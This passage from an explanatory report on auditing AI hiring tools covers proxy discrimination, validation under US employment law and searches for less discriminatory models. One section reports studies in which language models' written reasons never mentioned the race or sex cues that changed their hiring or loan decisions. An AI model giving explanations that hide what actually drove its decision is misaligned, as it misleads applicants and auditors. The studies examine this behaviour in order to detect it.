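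Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts, so their study doesn't show whether the newer models they tested would do better with realistic ones. An auditor should copy the employer's real prompt, including the company description and any instruction about how selective to be.

### Inferring a group and using it

Chen and Xiao also asked the models to identify each applicant's background from résumés that had no names and listed English as the only language. The models chose the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were right every time when the additional information was explicit, but between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, when it was subtle. An earlier study, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), had led Chen and Xiao to ask whether removing the language field would be enough to hide an applicant's background, and these results show that it is not.

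A model that can work out an applicant's group when asked does not necessarily use that information to screen applicants. It uses the information only if changing it would change the decision. Likewise, an input can be associated with a group without influencing the output. Even finding demographic information in a model's internal calculations is not enough to show use, because, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points out, that information may have had no effect on the recommendation. When Chen and Xiao asked models for a suitability score out of 100, the average difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since all the applicants were well qualified and received similar scores.

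#### Changing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks tested more directly whether models use proxies. They removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Several models favoured applicants from the historically black colleges. The models may have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige.

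To find out, the researchers changed how the models represented race. At each stage of its calculations, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points for texts about black people and for texts about white people. The line between the two averages gives a direction, u, that tracks race. They then moved every point to the same position along that line:

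v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original point, v · u is its position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are at 3 and −1, b is 1, so a résumé at 2.5 moves to 1. Its position in every direction at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers did the same for sex.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also shrank the college gap, even though the researchers had found the race direction using separate texts that never mentioned these colleges. That is good evidence that the models were using the colleges partly as a sign of race, though the direction may also carry other information that correlates with race.

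The method lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial service usually lacks.

### Whether a model's reasons reveal the cue

Proxies would be much easier to find if models named them when explaining their decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations written by models with significant gaps for mentions of race or sex, and found none. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either.

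*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for cues that affect a model's decisions. One language model reads a sample of applications, suggests possible cues, and writes versions with and without each one. The method compares the tested model's decisions on these versions using McNemar's test, then checks whether the cue is cited in the model's reasoning when the decision changed. The researchers called a bias undisclosed if it was cited in no more than 30% of those cases.

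One study tested seven models on 1,336 applications for a software-engineering job. Five had an undisclosed bias in favour of women, and five had one in favour of black applicants. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. In a similar test on loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of an application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in the first version and as acceptable in the second.

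Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related cue in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the method also counted statements that a cue was irrelevant as disclosure, so Grok's reasoning may disclose less than the 67.5% figure suggests. The method found 85% of the secret biases that the researchers planted in a model, but it can only find cues that a person or model has proposed for testing.

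Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may give more accurate explanations. Until that is shown, an auditor should use a model's explanation for ideas to test, but not as evidence that a cue had no effect.

### Matched pairs and selection rates compared

Suppose the invented employer replaces its scoring model with a language model that ignores names and makes the same recommendations as the distance model. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but a matched-pair test that changes only the names finds no gap, because both versions of each résumé have the same address.

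If the auditor changes the address instead, the same applicants pass about 41% of the time when they live nearby and 20% when they don't. This isolates the effect of distance. To show that distance harms group B, the auditor also needs to know that group B's applicants are much more likely to live far away.

Selection rates can also hide a penalty that matched pairs would reveal. If group B's applicants were slightly better qualified, 43% of them might pass on merit, compared with 40% of group A. A model that lowered group B's pass rate by three percentage points because of applicants' names would recommend 40% of each group, giving a selection-rate ratio of 1. Testing the same résumés with different names would detect the penalty. This penalty is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact, because two people with the same qualifications receive different decisions.

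*PopResume* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. Its résumés follow US population statistics, so colleges, addresses and experience vary between groups roughly as they do in reality. The method divides a gap in scores into a direct effect of the group, an effect through job-related qualifications and an effect through proxies, though whoever runs the test still has to decide which parts of a résumé count as qualifications.

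Matched pairs can mislead when the changed résumé no longer describes a plausible person. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, tested a loan application that combined the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Putting a man's name on the résumé of someone who attended a women's college would test how the model handles an odd combination rather than how it treats men. The auditor can keep the person believable by changing related details together, but then can't tell which detail mattered without testing every combination of them, as Keita and colleagues did with names and descriptive words.

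Adding a cue to a résumé that had none causes a different problem. When Ul Haq and colleagues added names to anonymous résumés, JEV ranked the male versions 0.37 places lower on average and the female versions 0.12 places lower. Comparing each version only with the original would suggest a bias against both sexes. The useful comparison is between the two named versions, which differ by a quarter of a place in pools of 41 to 65 applicants.

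## Judging whether a disparity is justified by the job

Selection rates and matched pairs can show that the distance input lowers group B's chances, but not whether the employer has a good reason to use it. Suppose the invented employer says that people who live more than 15 miles away often resign within six months, and that replacing them is expensive. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 requires the employer to demonstrate that using distance is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity.

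### Three kinds of validation

Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), an employer can validate a procedure in three ways.

Criterion validation compares people's scores with a measure of how well they do the job. A warehouse could give applicants a packing test, hire some of them without looking at the results, and check six months later whether those with higher scores pack more boxes. It could get an answer sooner by testing its current packers. The agencies generally treat a procedure as related to the job measure if the correlation between the two is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. They set no minimum correlation, but they look closely at a weak one from a large study if the procedure has a large adverse impact.

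Content validation requires the test to be a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Employers can't use it to justify tests of traits like intelligence, personality or judgement, or of skills that new employees learn on the job.

Construct validation concerns an underlying trait. An employer that believes crane operators need good spatial ability, for example, would have to show that its test measures that ability and that operators with more of it do important parts of the job better. The agencies warned that this takes an "extensive and arduous" series of studies.

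Most learned models need criterion validation because their inputs, such as whether an applicant lives near the warehouse, are not samples of the work, such as packing. A vendor that claims to measure altruism or risk-taking through games needs construct validation as well. An employer can rely on a vendor's study if it meets the Guidelines' standards and the job studied involves substantially the same work as the employer's, but the employer remains responsible for compliance. Sales literature, testimonials and the number of other companies using the product don't count as evidence.

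### Why the study in Albemarle failed

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) concerned a paper mill in North Carolina that had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. After that, black workers could transfer into those jobs if they passed two general ability tests, but few did. Some white employees already in high-ranking jobs could not pass the tests either.

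Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to carry out. The officials compared the test scores of 105 employees, in ten groups of jobs, with rankings by supervisors. One test correlated significantly with the rankings in three groups, and at least one version of the other test did in seven. The combination of tests that applicants had to pass correlated significantly in only two. The trial judge accepted this as proof that the tests were related to the jobs.

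The Supreme Court found four defects:

1. The results were a patchwork, and nobody had analysed what skills the jobs required, so there was no basis for extending a good result from one job to another.
2. The company had asked supervisors which employees "did a better job", without saying what that meant. Nobody could tell what the rankings measured.
3. Most of the employees were near the top of their departments, whereas the company used the tests to choose people for entry-level jobs.
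4. The study covered experienced workers, all but four of them white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

The Court added that judges should be wary of a study run by an interested party just before a trial.

A developer could easily repeat these mistakes with far more data. The pymetrics models, for example, identified applicants who resembled a client's current employees, but this doesn't establish that such people do the job better than those the employer turned away. Similarly, if supervisor ratings are vague, training a model on 100,000 of them doesn't make them clearer.

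### Whether correlation is enough

*Albemarle*'s tests existed before anyone checked whether they predicted performance, but developers build a learned model to predict its label, so its outputs will almost certainly correlate with that label. With 3,000 training records, any correlation above about 0.036 is statistically significant, though an input with a correlation that weak explains only roughly a thousandth of the variation in the label.

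Barocas and Selbst raised this problem with the EEOC in 2015. They explained that a court would first ask whether the outcome the model predicts matters to the job, and then whether the model predicts it. An employer is unlikely to use a model that predicts nothing, so the court's decision would depend almost entirely on the choice of outcome. If the training data are biased, the developer has no unbiased data for comparison, and "standard tests of validity will report good performance". A plaintiff who can see the disparity but can't identify its cause would struggle to rebut those test results.

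Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, argued that if a correlation were enough to prove job-relatedness, the requirement would be "a tautology rather than a meaningful legal test". Kim would also make the employer prove that the model is statistically valid, meaning that errors, unrepresentative records or badly chosen variables have not biased it. The model must also be substantively meaningful, so that a court can judge whether the employer has a legitimate reason to rely on what it measures. Kim puts this burden on the employer because applicants rarely have the training data, and vendors tend to treat the data and the model as trade secrets.

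Kim gives the example of a study in which employees who had installed a new web browser, instead of using the one that came with their computer, stayed longer in their jobs. An unrecorded trait may explain both facts, or the link may be a coincidence. Kim would not let an employer rely on such a link merely because it appears in the data. Grimmelmann and Westreich make a similar argument in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, through an imaginary ruling by the Supreme Court of Zootopia.

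People who design hiring tests tend to put more weight on prediction. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes professional principles under which a test should not systematically overestimate or underestimate one group's performance. Those principles explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. On this view, if employees who live farther away resign more often in both groups, the model's prediction reflects a real difference, and the employer may use it without fully explaining why people leave. Requiring an explanation could also push employers back towards interviews and intuition, which are harder to check.

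This is a good argument when the label is trustworthy, but it doesn't help when the label is biased, because a model can accurately predict prejudiced ratings for every group. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* takes an intermediate position. It proposes replacing significance tests with a more flexible test of whether a correlation is reasonable evidence. It would also require the model to reflect the job's essential and important functions, as identified by a proper job analysis.

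### Five questions about the distance input

Suppose the vendor trains the distance model on the same 3,000 past employees, but with a new label, whether each person resigned within six months. Of the 2,400 who lived nearby, 480 (20%) resigned that early, compared with 213 (35.5%) of the 600 who lived far away. The correlation is only 0.15, but z is about 8, so chance is not a plausible explanation. An auditor should still ask five questions before accepting the employer's defence.

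#### Does the label measure the job?

Under the Guidelines, an employer can use length of service, absence or lateness as a measure of performance without a full job analysis if it can show that the measure is important in its workplace. The "rarely late" label that Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised might therefore qualify. Early resignation is a reasonable label for a job with months of training but a poor one for a ten-week Christmas contract. It also covers only part of the job, so a model trained on resignations alone would rank a slow packer who is likely to stay above a fast one who might leave.

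The best-known example of a bad stand-in label comes from health care. US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients at one hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

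At the score that led to automatic enrolment, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. The algorithm therefore rated them as less needy than equally sick white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the enrolment score, and the researchers estimated that giving equally sick patients equal priority would have raised that share to 46.5%.

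An audit of the inputs would have missed the problem. The algorithm did not use race, and the inputs it did use, such as diagnoses, medicines and past costs, were ones a doctor would expect. It also predicted costs about equally well for both groups. An auditor might have found that some inputs were associated with race, but deleting them would not have changed what the algorithm was built to predict.

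Selection rates would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the enrolment score, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients. The rate was still too low for how sick they were. The researchers could see this because they had a separate measure of health. When they trained new models on the same kind of data, the black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

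The invented employer's auditor needs a similar second measure, such as packing speed or error rates, to compare with the model's predictions.

#### Did biased decisions produce it?

The agencies that issued the Guidelines warned employers to check supervisors' ratings for bias and to keep test scores from influencing those ratings. The same precautions apply to a learned model. If managers see that the model gave someone a low score, they may rate that person harshly, and their ratings will then seem to confirm the prediction.

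An employer can influence who resigns, even though a resignation looks more objective than a rating. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that a hostile workplace can make people perform worse, so even accurate records of their performance reflect how the employer treated them.

Suppose the site's late shift ends after the last bus. Half of the distant employees on that shift resigned early, compared with 20% of distant employees on the day shift and 20% of nearby employees on either shift. Managers had assigned the late shift to 300 of group B's 500 distant employees, but to only 10 of group A's 100. Distance was therefore linked to resignation only through the late shift, and the effect fell mostly on group B because of how managers assigned shifts. The model learned the resulting pattern as an effect of where people live. If the current vacancies are for the day shift, distance does not help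 predict whether applicants will stay.

#### Does the model predict equally well in each group?

Without the shift records, an auditor could still find a warning sign by separating the groups:

| Resigned within six months | Nearby | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 380 of 1,900 (20%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |
| Group B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |
| Everyone | 480 of 2,400 (20%) | 213 of 600 (35.5%) |

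The correlation is 0.15 overall, but 0.20 in group B and 0.02 in group A. The three-point difference between nearby and distant employees in group A could easily be due to chance.

The Guidelines define a procedure as unfair if one group does better in the job than its scores indicate, compared with other groups. An employer that finds this can replace the procedure or adjust how it uses the scores, so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success. Here the model predicts a 35.5% risk for every distant employee, which overstates the risk in group A and slightly understates it in group B. By this definition alone, the model is unfair to distant applicants in group A. The auditor should treat the unequal results as a reason to find out what differs between the groups, which again points to the rota.

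Unequal accuracy can also come from too few examples from one group. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer whose few successful older workers have different credentials from its many successful younger ones. The model learns mostly from the younger workers and undervalues the qualities that predict success among the older ones. Small numbers also make unequal accuracy hard to test for. The agencies generally don't expect small employers to study fairness between groups, and the four black employees in *Albemarle* were too few to establish anything.

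#### Does it hold for new applicants?

A developer who tries many inputs will find some that match the label by chance, just as an auditor who tests many jobs will find some false gaps. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which the developer trains the model on some records and measures its accuracy on the others. The Guidelines recommended this in 1978, because formulas fitted to one sample tend to look more accurate than they are.

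Cross-validation on past employees does not show that the model works for applicants, which was the fourth defect in *Albemarle*. Conditions can also change. Suppose the bus company adds a later service, and only 42 of the next 200 distant recruits (21%) resign early. The model would still pass cross-validation on the old records, but distance would no longer help predict early resignation.

Applicants' use of AI could have a similar effect. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cites a study in which average scores on employment tests hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against widespread score inflation on those tests, but they could still now measure something different.

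#### Does the disputed input add anything?

A model can be accurate overall even if one of its inputs contributes almost nothing. The auditor can find out what distance contributes by comparing the model with a version trained without distance.

The distance model recommends 490 nearby applicants and 60 distant ones. At the old resignation rates, about 119 of these 550 people would resign early if the employer hired them all. Suppose a model without distance also recommended 550 people, but chose nearby and distant applicants at the same rate. It would recommend about 440 nearby applicants and 110 distant ones. About 127 of these 550 would resign early if all were hired. The employer hires only 60 people, so using distance would prevent slightly less than one early resignation. The distance model would also recommend about 33 fewer people from group B than the model without distance.

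This comparison is more useful than the z of 8 because the employer can work out what one resignation costs, and a court can weigh that against the effect on applicants. The calculation favors the employer because it assumes the new recruits will work the same shifts as the old ones.

### Evidence about AI hiring tools

Vendors have published little of the evidence needed to answer these questions. Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments in April 2019. Fifteen mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance, but only five said anything about validation. Of those five, two only claimed to have done it, one gave some description, one offered a small case study and one had several studies. The companies may have had more evidence in private, and their practices may have changed since. This focus on bias over validation makes sense, because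 under the Guidelines a model that passes the four-fifths rule usually doesn't need validation.

General-purpose language models create a different problem from the one Barocas and Selbst described. An employer that uses such a model to score résumés has not trained it on any record of job performance, so there may be no evidence that the scores correlate with performance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports tests on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly more qualified. The models did not always choose that candidate, and they did worse when the two were similar, as real applicants probably often are. The paper also describes a way for employers to generate test pairs for their own jobs. These pairs can expose a bad screening tool with little effort, but passing the test shows only that a model can recognize qualifications, and the employer still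 needs evidence that those qualifications matter for the job.

Scoring every applicant in the same way is not enough to show that the job justifies a disparity. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), on automated interviews, distinguishes between an applicant who fails to demonstrate a skill and one who demonstrates that they lack it. Someone who gives a short answer about handling complaints may be good at it but have misunderstood the question. If a system gives both kinds of applicant the same low score, it could penalise a group whose members tend to answer briefly.

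The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members design hiring tests, recommended in 2023 that AI assessments face the same scrutiny as traditional ones. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* adds that validity applies to a particular use of a tool, not to the tool itself. A vendor's claim that its product is "validated" therefore means little until the employer knows which job it was validated for and against which outcome.

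### Demanding and lenient readings of business necessity

These questions matter legally only if the employer has to answer them, which depends on what "business necessity" means. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) sets out the two ends of a long debate over the term. On the broadest reading, any practice that raises profits is necessary because it helps the company avoid bankruptcy. On the narrowest, a practice is unnecessary if the company could drop it at modest cost and stay in business.

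Courts have used various standards between these. Barocas and Selbst noted that some required a "manifest relationship" between the requirement and the job, and others a significant correlation with important parts of the work. The invented employer's defence would succeed under some standards and fail under others:

| Standard | What the employer must show | Result for the distance input |
|---|---|---|
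| Justice Department, 2026 | A plausible link to a valid business purpose | Passes, probably without a study |
| Significant correlation | A link to an important part of the job that is unlikely to be chance | Passes if early resignation matters to the job |
| Uniform Guidelines | A suitable label, a significant correlation and, if feasible, a check for unfairness between groups | Doubtful, because the correlation is weak and the impact large |
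| Kim | Sound data and a meaningful relationship | Fails for the day shift and is arguable for the late shift |
| Minimum requirement | That people who live far away can't do the job | Fails, because nearly two-thirds of distant employees stayed |

Under the lenient standards, the employer can win without anyone looking at the rota, so an auditor has little to investigate. Barocas and Selbst thought that only the strictest standard, minimum requirement, could ensure that courts reject faulty models, but acknowledged that it would "all but halt the use of data mining entirely". It would also rule out many good tests, since a packing test can identify better packers even if some low scorers could do the job adequately.

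The Guidelines' approach seems the most sensible for learned models, because it requires stronger evidence from an employer when the procedure does more harm. A correlation of 0.15 might be enough for an input that barely affects the gap between groups, but not for one that causes nearly all of it. An employer that ranks applicants may also need stronger evidence than one that only sets a pass mark, if ranking has the larger adverse impact.

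Some judges have relied on common sense instead of formal validation. Barocas and Selbst suggested that this could work against employers, because many of the patterns that models find are hard to explain. A judge might well be sceptical of an employer that preferred applicants who used a particular web browser. The judge would probably be less sceptical of a preference for applicants who lived nearby, since nearly everyone can imagine quitting a job because of a long commute, and the judge might never ask which shift the vacancies were for.

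## Searching for a less discriminatory model

Even if a court accepts that distance predicts something the job requires, rejected applicants can still win by proving that another practice would serve the employer as well with a smaller disparity. Courts have decided few cases on this ground. The Supreme Court described the step in *Albemarle* but did not need to apply it, because the paper mill had already failed to show that its tests were related to the jobs. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, call such alternatives "a legal backwater".

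Alternatives were hard to evaluate because the two sides usually had to compare unlike things. A plaintiff might propose replacing a written exam with a practical exercise, but nobody could know who would pass the exercise, or how well it picked supervisors, without running it. In *Johnson v. City of Memphis* (2014), the Sixth Circuit pointed out that the plaintiffs had no data showing that simulations were as valid as other practical tests and less discriminatory. Lending cases tended to settle before anyone discussed alternatives in detail, according to *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024).

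Learned models are much easier to compare because a developer can train a second model, run both on the same records, and count how many people each classifies correctly and how many it selects from each group.

### Why alternatives usually exist

In practice, many models perform about equally well on the same prediction problem while treating individuals and groups differently, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. A change made for fairness therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Suppose the best possible model predicts correctly for nine out of ten people. Ten different models can achieve this, each wrong about a different person, and some of them will select more people from one group than others do. The invented employer's distance model is wrong about 29% of people, so there are far more ways to distribute its errors.

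Developers find only a few of these models because they make many small choices along the way, such as how to fill in missing values or how long to train. Each choice rules out other models, and nobody checks whether those would have had a smaller gap. Black and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers randomly varied parts of the training process for a criminal-risk tool. The researchers found models within 1% of the original's accuracy whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10% lower.

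Black and colleagues conclude that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists. This is probably true for models with error rates like these, but the improvement may be small, as they acknowledge. A pattern of errors may also be possible in theory even if no sensible model would produce it.

### Running a search

The developer first chooses a measure of performance and decides how much of it the employer could lose without any practical effect. The developer should set this tolerance before seeing results, because an employer who had seen them could make it just tight enough to exclude every model it didn't want to adopt. Suppose the invented employer's vendor measures the share of past employees whose ratings the model predicts correctly, and sets a tolerance of half a percentage point.

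Next the developer generates candidate models. The easiest method is to retrain with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The developer can also leave out inputs, strengthen the penalty that keeps the model simple, or use a debiasing method that trains the model for parity between groups. Debiasing often requires group data during training, while the other methods require it only for testing the finished models.

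The vendor then compares all the candidates on validation records, which it has kept out of training:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2% | 9.8 points |
| Same inputs, new seed | 71.3% | 8.9 points |
| Without distance | 70.9% | 5.2 points |
| Without distance or college | 70.3% | 6.0 points |
| Without distance, simpler model | 70.1% | 4.1 points |
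| Debiased during training | 69.0% | 0.8 points |

Two of the six candidates can be ruled out because another candidate is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The original is slightly worse on both measures than the same model with a new seed, and leaving out both college and distance is worse on both than leaving out distance alone. Among the other four, models with smaller gaps are less accurate. If the vendor would accept losing up to half a point of accuracy, it would choose the model without distance. If it would accept losing up to one and a half points, it would choose the simpler model.

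The chosen model needs one more test on fresh data, because the vendor picked it partly for its results on the validation records. The vendor runs it on another 1,500 past employees, and its accuracy is 70.6%, compared with 71.0% for the original model. Among the site's applicants, it recommends 385 of 1,000 people in group A (38.5%) and 165 of 500 in group B (33%). The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. The difference between the groups is still statistically significant, although z falls from 3.79 to about 2.1.

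### Whether the alternative is equally effective

The difference between 71.0% and 70.6% is six employees out of 1,500. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so an auditor who treated them as independent would conclude that dropping distance could lower accuracy by up to 3.7 points or raise it by up to 2.9.

But the models are not independent, because they share most of their inputs and score the same people. Suppose they agree on 1,440 of the employees and, of the other 60, the distance model gets 33 right and the alternative gets 27. Only these 60 cases affect the comparison, which narrows the range to between a loss of 1.4 points and a gain of 0.6. McNemar's test, the one used for matched résumés, gives a χ² of 0.42, well below the 3.84 needed for significance.

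Pairing matters just as much for the gap between groups. Suppose that when distance is removed from the model, 20 people in group A lose a recommendation and 5 gain one, while in group B 20 gain one and 5 lose one. The gap falls from 10 points to 5.5. Treating the two gaps as independent gives a z of only 1.2 for the improvement, so it could easily be luck. Comparing the two decisions on each applicant gives a z of about 4.

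With so few disputed cases, the lack of a significant loss does not prove that the models are equally good. A better test is whether the whole range of plausible losses falls within the tolerance, and here it does not. If the true loss is 0.4 points, the vendor would need roughly 4,300 employees to show that the loss is below one point, and about 150,000 to show that it is below half a point. Few employers have that many records, so almost no alternative could be proved to meet a very tight tolerance.

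Comparing how many good choices each model would make is more informative. Suppose that of the 60 employees on whom the models disagree, only the distance model would have recommended 30, of whom 18 earned good ratings. Only the alternative would have recommended the other 30, of whom 15 did. The alternative would therefore make three fewer good choices among about 550 recommendations. Since managers hire only 60 people per round, the employer would lose about one good hire every three rounds, and 15 more people from group B would be recommended each round.

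Courts disagree about whether that is close enough. In *Watson*, four justices said an alternative should be "equally as effective", taking cost into account, and a majority adopted that view in *Wards Cove*. Congress responded in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, without saying what that law was. Since then, some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative. The Seventh Circuit has asked for "substantially equal validity", and the Eleventh for an alternative that is "comparably as effective". The invented alternative would probably pass the last two tests and might fail the first. It would also be hard to defend under the Justice Department's 2026 reading, which defers to the employer whenever effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

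### Why good results on old data are not enough

A plaintiff can nearly always produce a model that looks better on existing records. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves this with a deliberately absurd example, which uses one set of records with known outcomes and another of real applicants. If no two people are identical, a rule can select exactly the successful people in the first set and everybody in the second. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and shows no disparity on the second, but it is useless for the next applicant. No clear line separates it from an ordinary complex model that has memorised its training data.

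Developers normally guard against overfitting with held-out data, but by the time a case reaches court the plaintiff may have seen all the available data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by how a court can reasonably expect it to perform in future. If a plaintiff proposes replacing a simple formula with a huge neural network, better results on old records should not be enough to show that the network qualifies.

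The method that Gillis and colleagues developed shows how much difference fresh data can make. It searches all linear models (weighted sums of the inputs with a cut-off) for the one with the smallest gap between groups. It considers only models whose false positive and false negative rates are no higher than the original's, apart from any small allowance the auditor sets. In lending, this means the new model can't reject a larger share of the people who would repay or approve a larger share of those who would default. A limit on overall accuracy would let a model make more errors of one kind if it made fewer of the other, which could be expensive.

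The software reports the best model it has found and a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve. If the model's gap equals that limit, no linear model can do better on that data. If the best model barely improves on the original, the lender has evidence that no worthwhile linear alternative exists. A more complex model, or one with different inputs, might still do better.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public data sets, two kinds of original model and three situations, such as a lender tightening its standards. They measured the gap between groups in how often each model rejected people who would have had the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The software found a model with a smaller gap in every audit, and in 14 it proved within an hour that its answer was optimal. In one audit of credit data, the gap between people with and without a thin credit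 file fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points, and from 10.2 to 2.3 on separate test data.

On the test data, the gap was smaller in 15 of the 18 audits, but the limits on errors held much less often. In 16 audits, at least one error rate was higher than the original model's. The worst results came from a German data set of only 1,000 borrowers. In one of those audits, the alternative approved 62.3% of the people who would default, compared with 34.4% for the original, which is too large a difference for a lender to call the two equally effective. The software had found real alternatives for the 200 people it searched on, but many of them no longer qualified when tested on another 200.

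#### Which data a court should use

Once a model is in use, a plaintiff can also see which real applicants it selected. Suppose two models looked identical during development and the employer picked one arbitrarily, but a year later the applicant data show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that this is poor evidence of past wrongdoing, since the employer could not have known. It is still a good reason to change models now. They leave courts to decide how to balance judging past conduct fairly against reducing the gap in future, but a court could reasonably order the change without awarding damages for the past.

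### Limits on what a search can find

An employer may argue that reducing the gap in selection rates any further would necessarily make the model less accurate. This is true past a certain point. If 62% of group A and 38% of group B earn good ratings, a perfectly accurate model selects 62% of A and 38% of B, so equalising the rates requires some errors.

Laufer and colleagues calculated where this limit begins. When both kinds of error count equally, their result reduces to a short formula:

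highest accuracy with equal selection rates = 1 − (smaller group's share of people) × (difference in success rates)

For the 1,500 held-out employees, a third of them in group B, the accuracy limit is 1 − 0.333 × 0.24, or 92%. The way to equalise the rates with the fewest errors is to select another 120 people from group B, who would all count as errors. A model that is right 71% of the time is well below the limit, so the limit gives the employer no defence. It also does not show that anyone could train a model with equal rates and 71% accuracy, because the calculation assumes that each person's outcome is known before the decision.

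The employer might argue instead that the search is too hard for a computer. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But they also proved that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently find a model as close to the optimum as it likes. If the law requires an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, a near-optimal model is enough.

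A simple search can help too. Laufer and colleagues retrained one kind of model on random samples of US census records, up to 100 times, and kept the version with the smallest measured gap. They repeated this process 2,000 times. The more models they trained, the smaller the average gap on new data, with no loss of performance. But the chance that they had picked the best candidate fell, because a longer list contains more models that look good by luck. An employer that has searched in good faith may therefore still have rejected a model that later turns out better.

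#### When to stop

Black and colleagues quote a vendor that found no suitable alternative models in 100 attempts but found some in 300. Critics have asked how an employer could know it has searched enough.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop training new models. The developer states in advance the cost of training another model, c, and the value of a one-unit reduction in the gap, b. The developer should stop once the expected reduction from one more model is no greater than c/b. If each model costs $50 to train and the employer values a one-point reduction at $5,000, the search should stop once another model is expected to reduce the gap by 0.01 points or less.

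The developer does not know the expected improvement, so after each model the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The limit remains valid even though the developer repeatedly checks the results to decide whether to continue. It also allows for error from measuring each gap on a limited number of people.

Each additional retraining soon brings little benefit. Suppose retraining the model without distance produces gaps that follow a bell curve, with an average of 5.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 10 models would have a gap of about 4.7 points on average, the best of 100 about 4.2, and the best of 1,000 about 3.9. In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and that in several cases fewer than ten models were enough.

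The main weakness is that the employer chooses b. An employer that places almost no value on reducing the gap could stop after the first model and still present a valid certificate. A court or regulator would need to set b, or at least question the employer's choice. The certificate also covers only the training procedure that the developer repeated, so retraining the distance model a million times would not show what would happen if distance were removed.

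Black and colleagues want courts to treat a reasonable search for alternatives as part of the employer's own defence, because a model is hardly "necessary" if a modest effort would have found a better one. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (2019) argued instead that an employer should be liable only if it had considered an alternative and rejected it. That rule would protect employers from liability for alternatives they hadn't considered, but it would also make never searching their safest option.

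### Searching without the employer's data

A rejected applicant can do very little to search for a less discriminatory model without access to the original model and its training data. Training an alternative to a large commercial system may also cost more than the claim is worth.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating whether a better model exists without building it. The method starts from the frontier on a plot of performance against the gap between groups, where improving one worsens the other. A model far from this frontier has many better alternatives. Finding the frontier for a large model would normally require training many large models.

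Their shortcut is a formula for how the frontier shifts as models and data sets grow. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to their results, and extrapolates to the size of the disputed model. To do this, the claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data the developer used. A judge might well order an employer to hand over this information, since it reveals little about the model itself.

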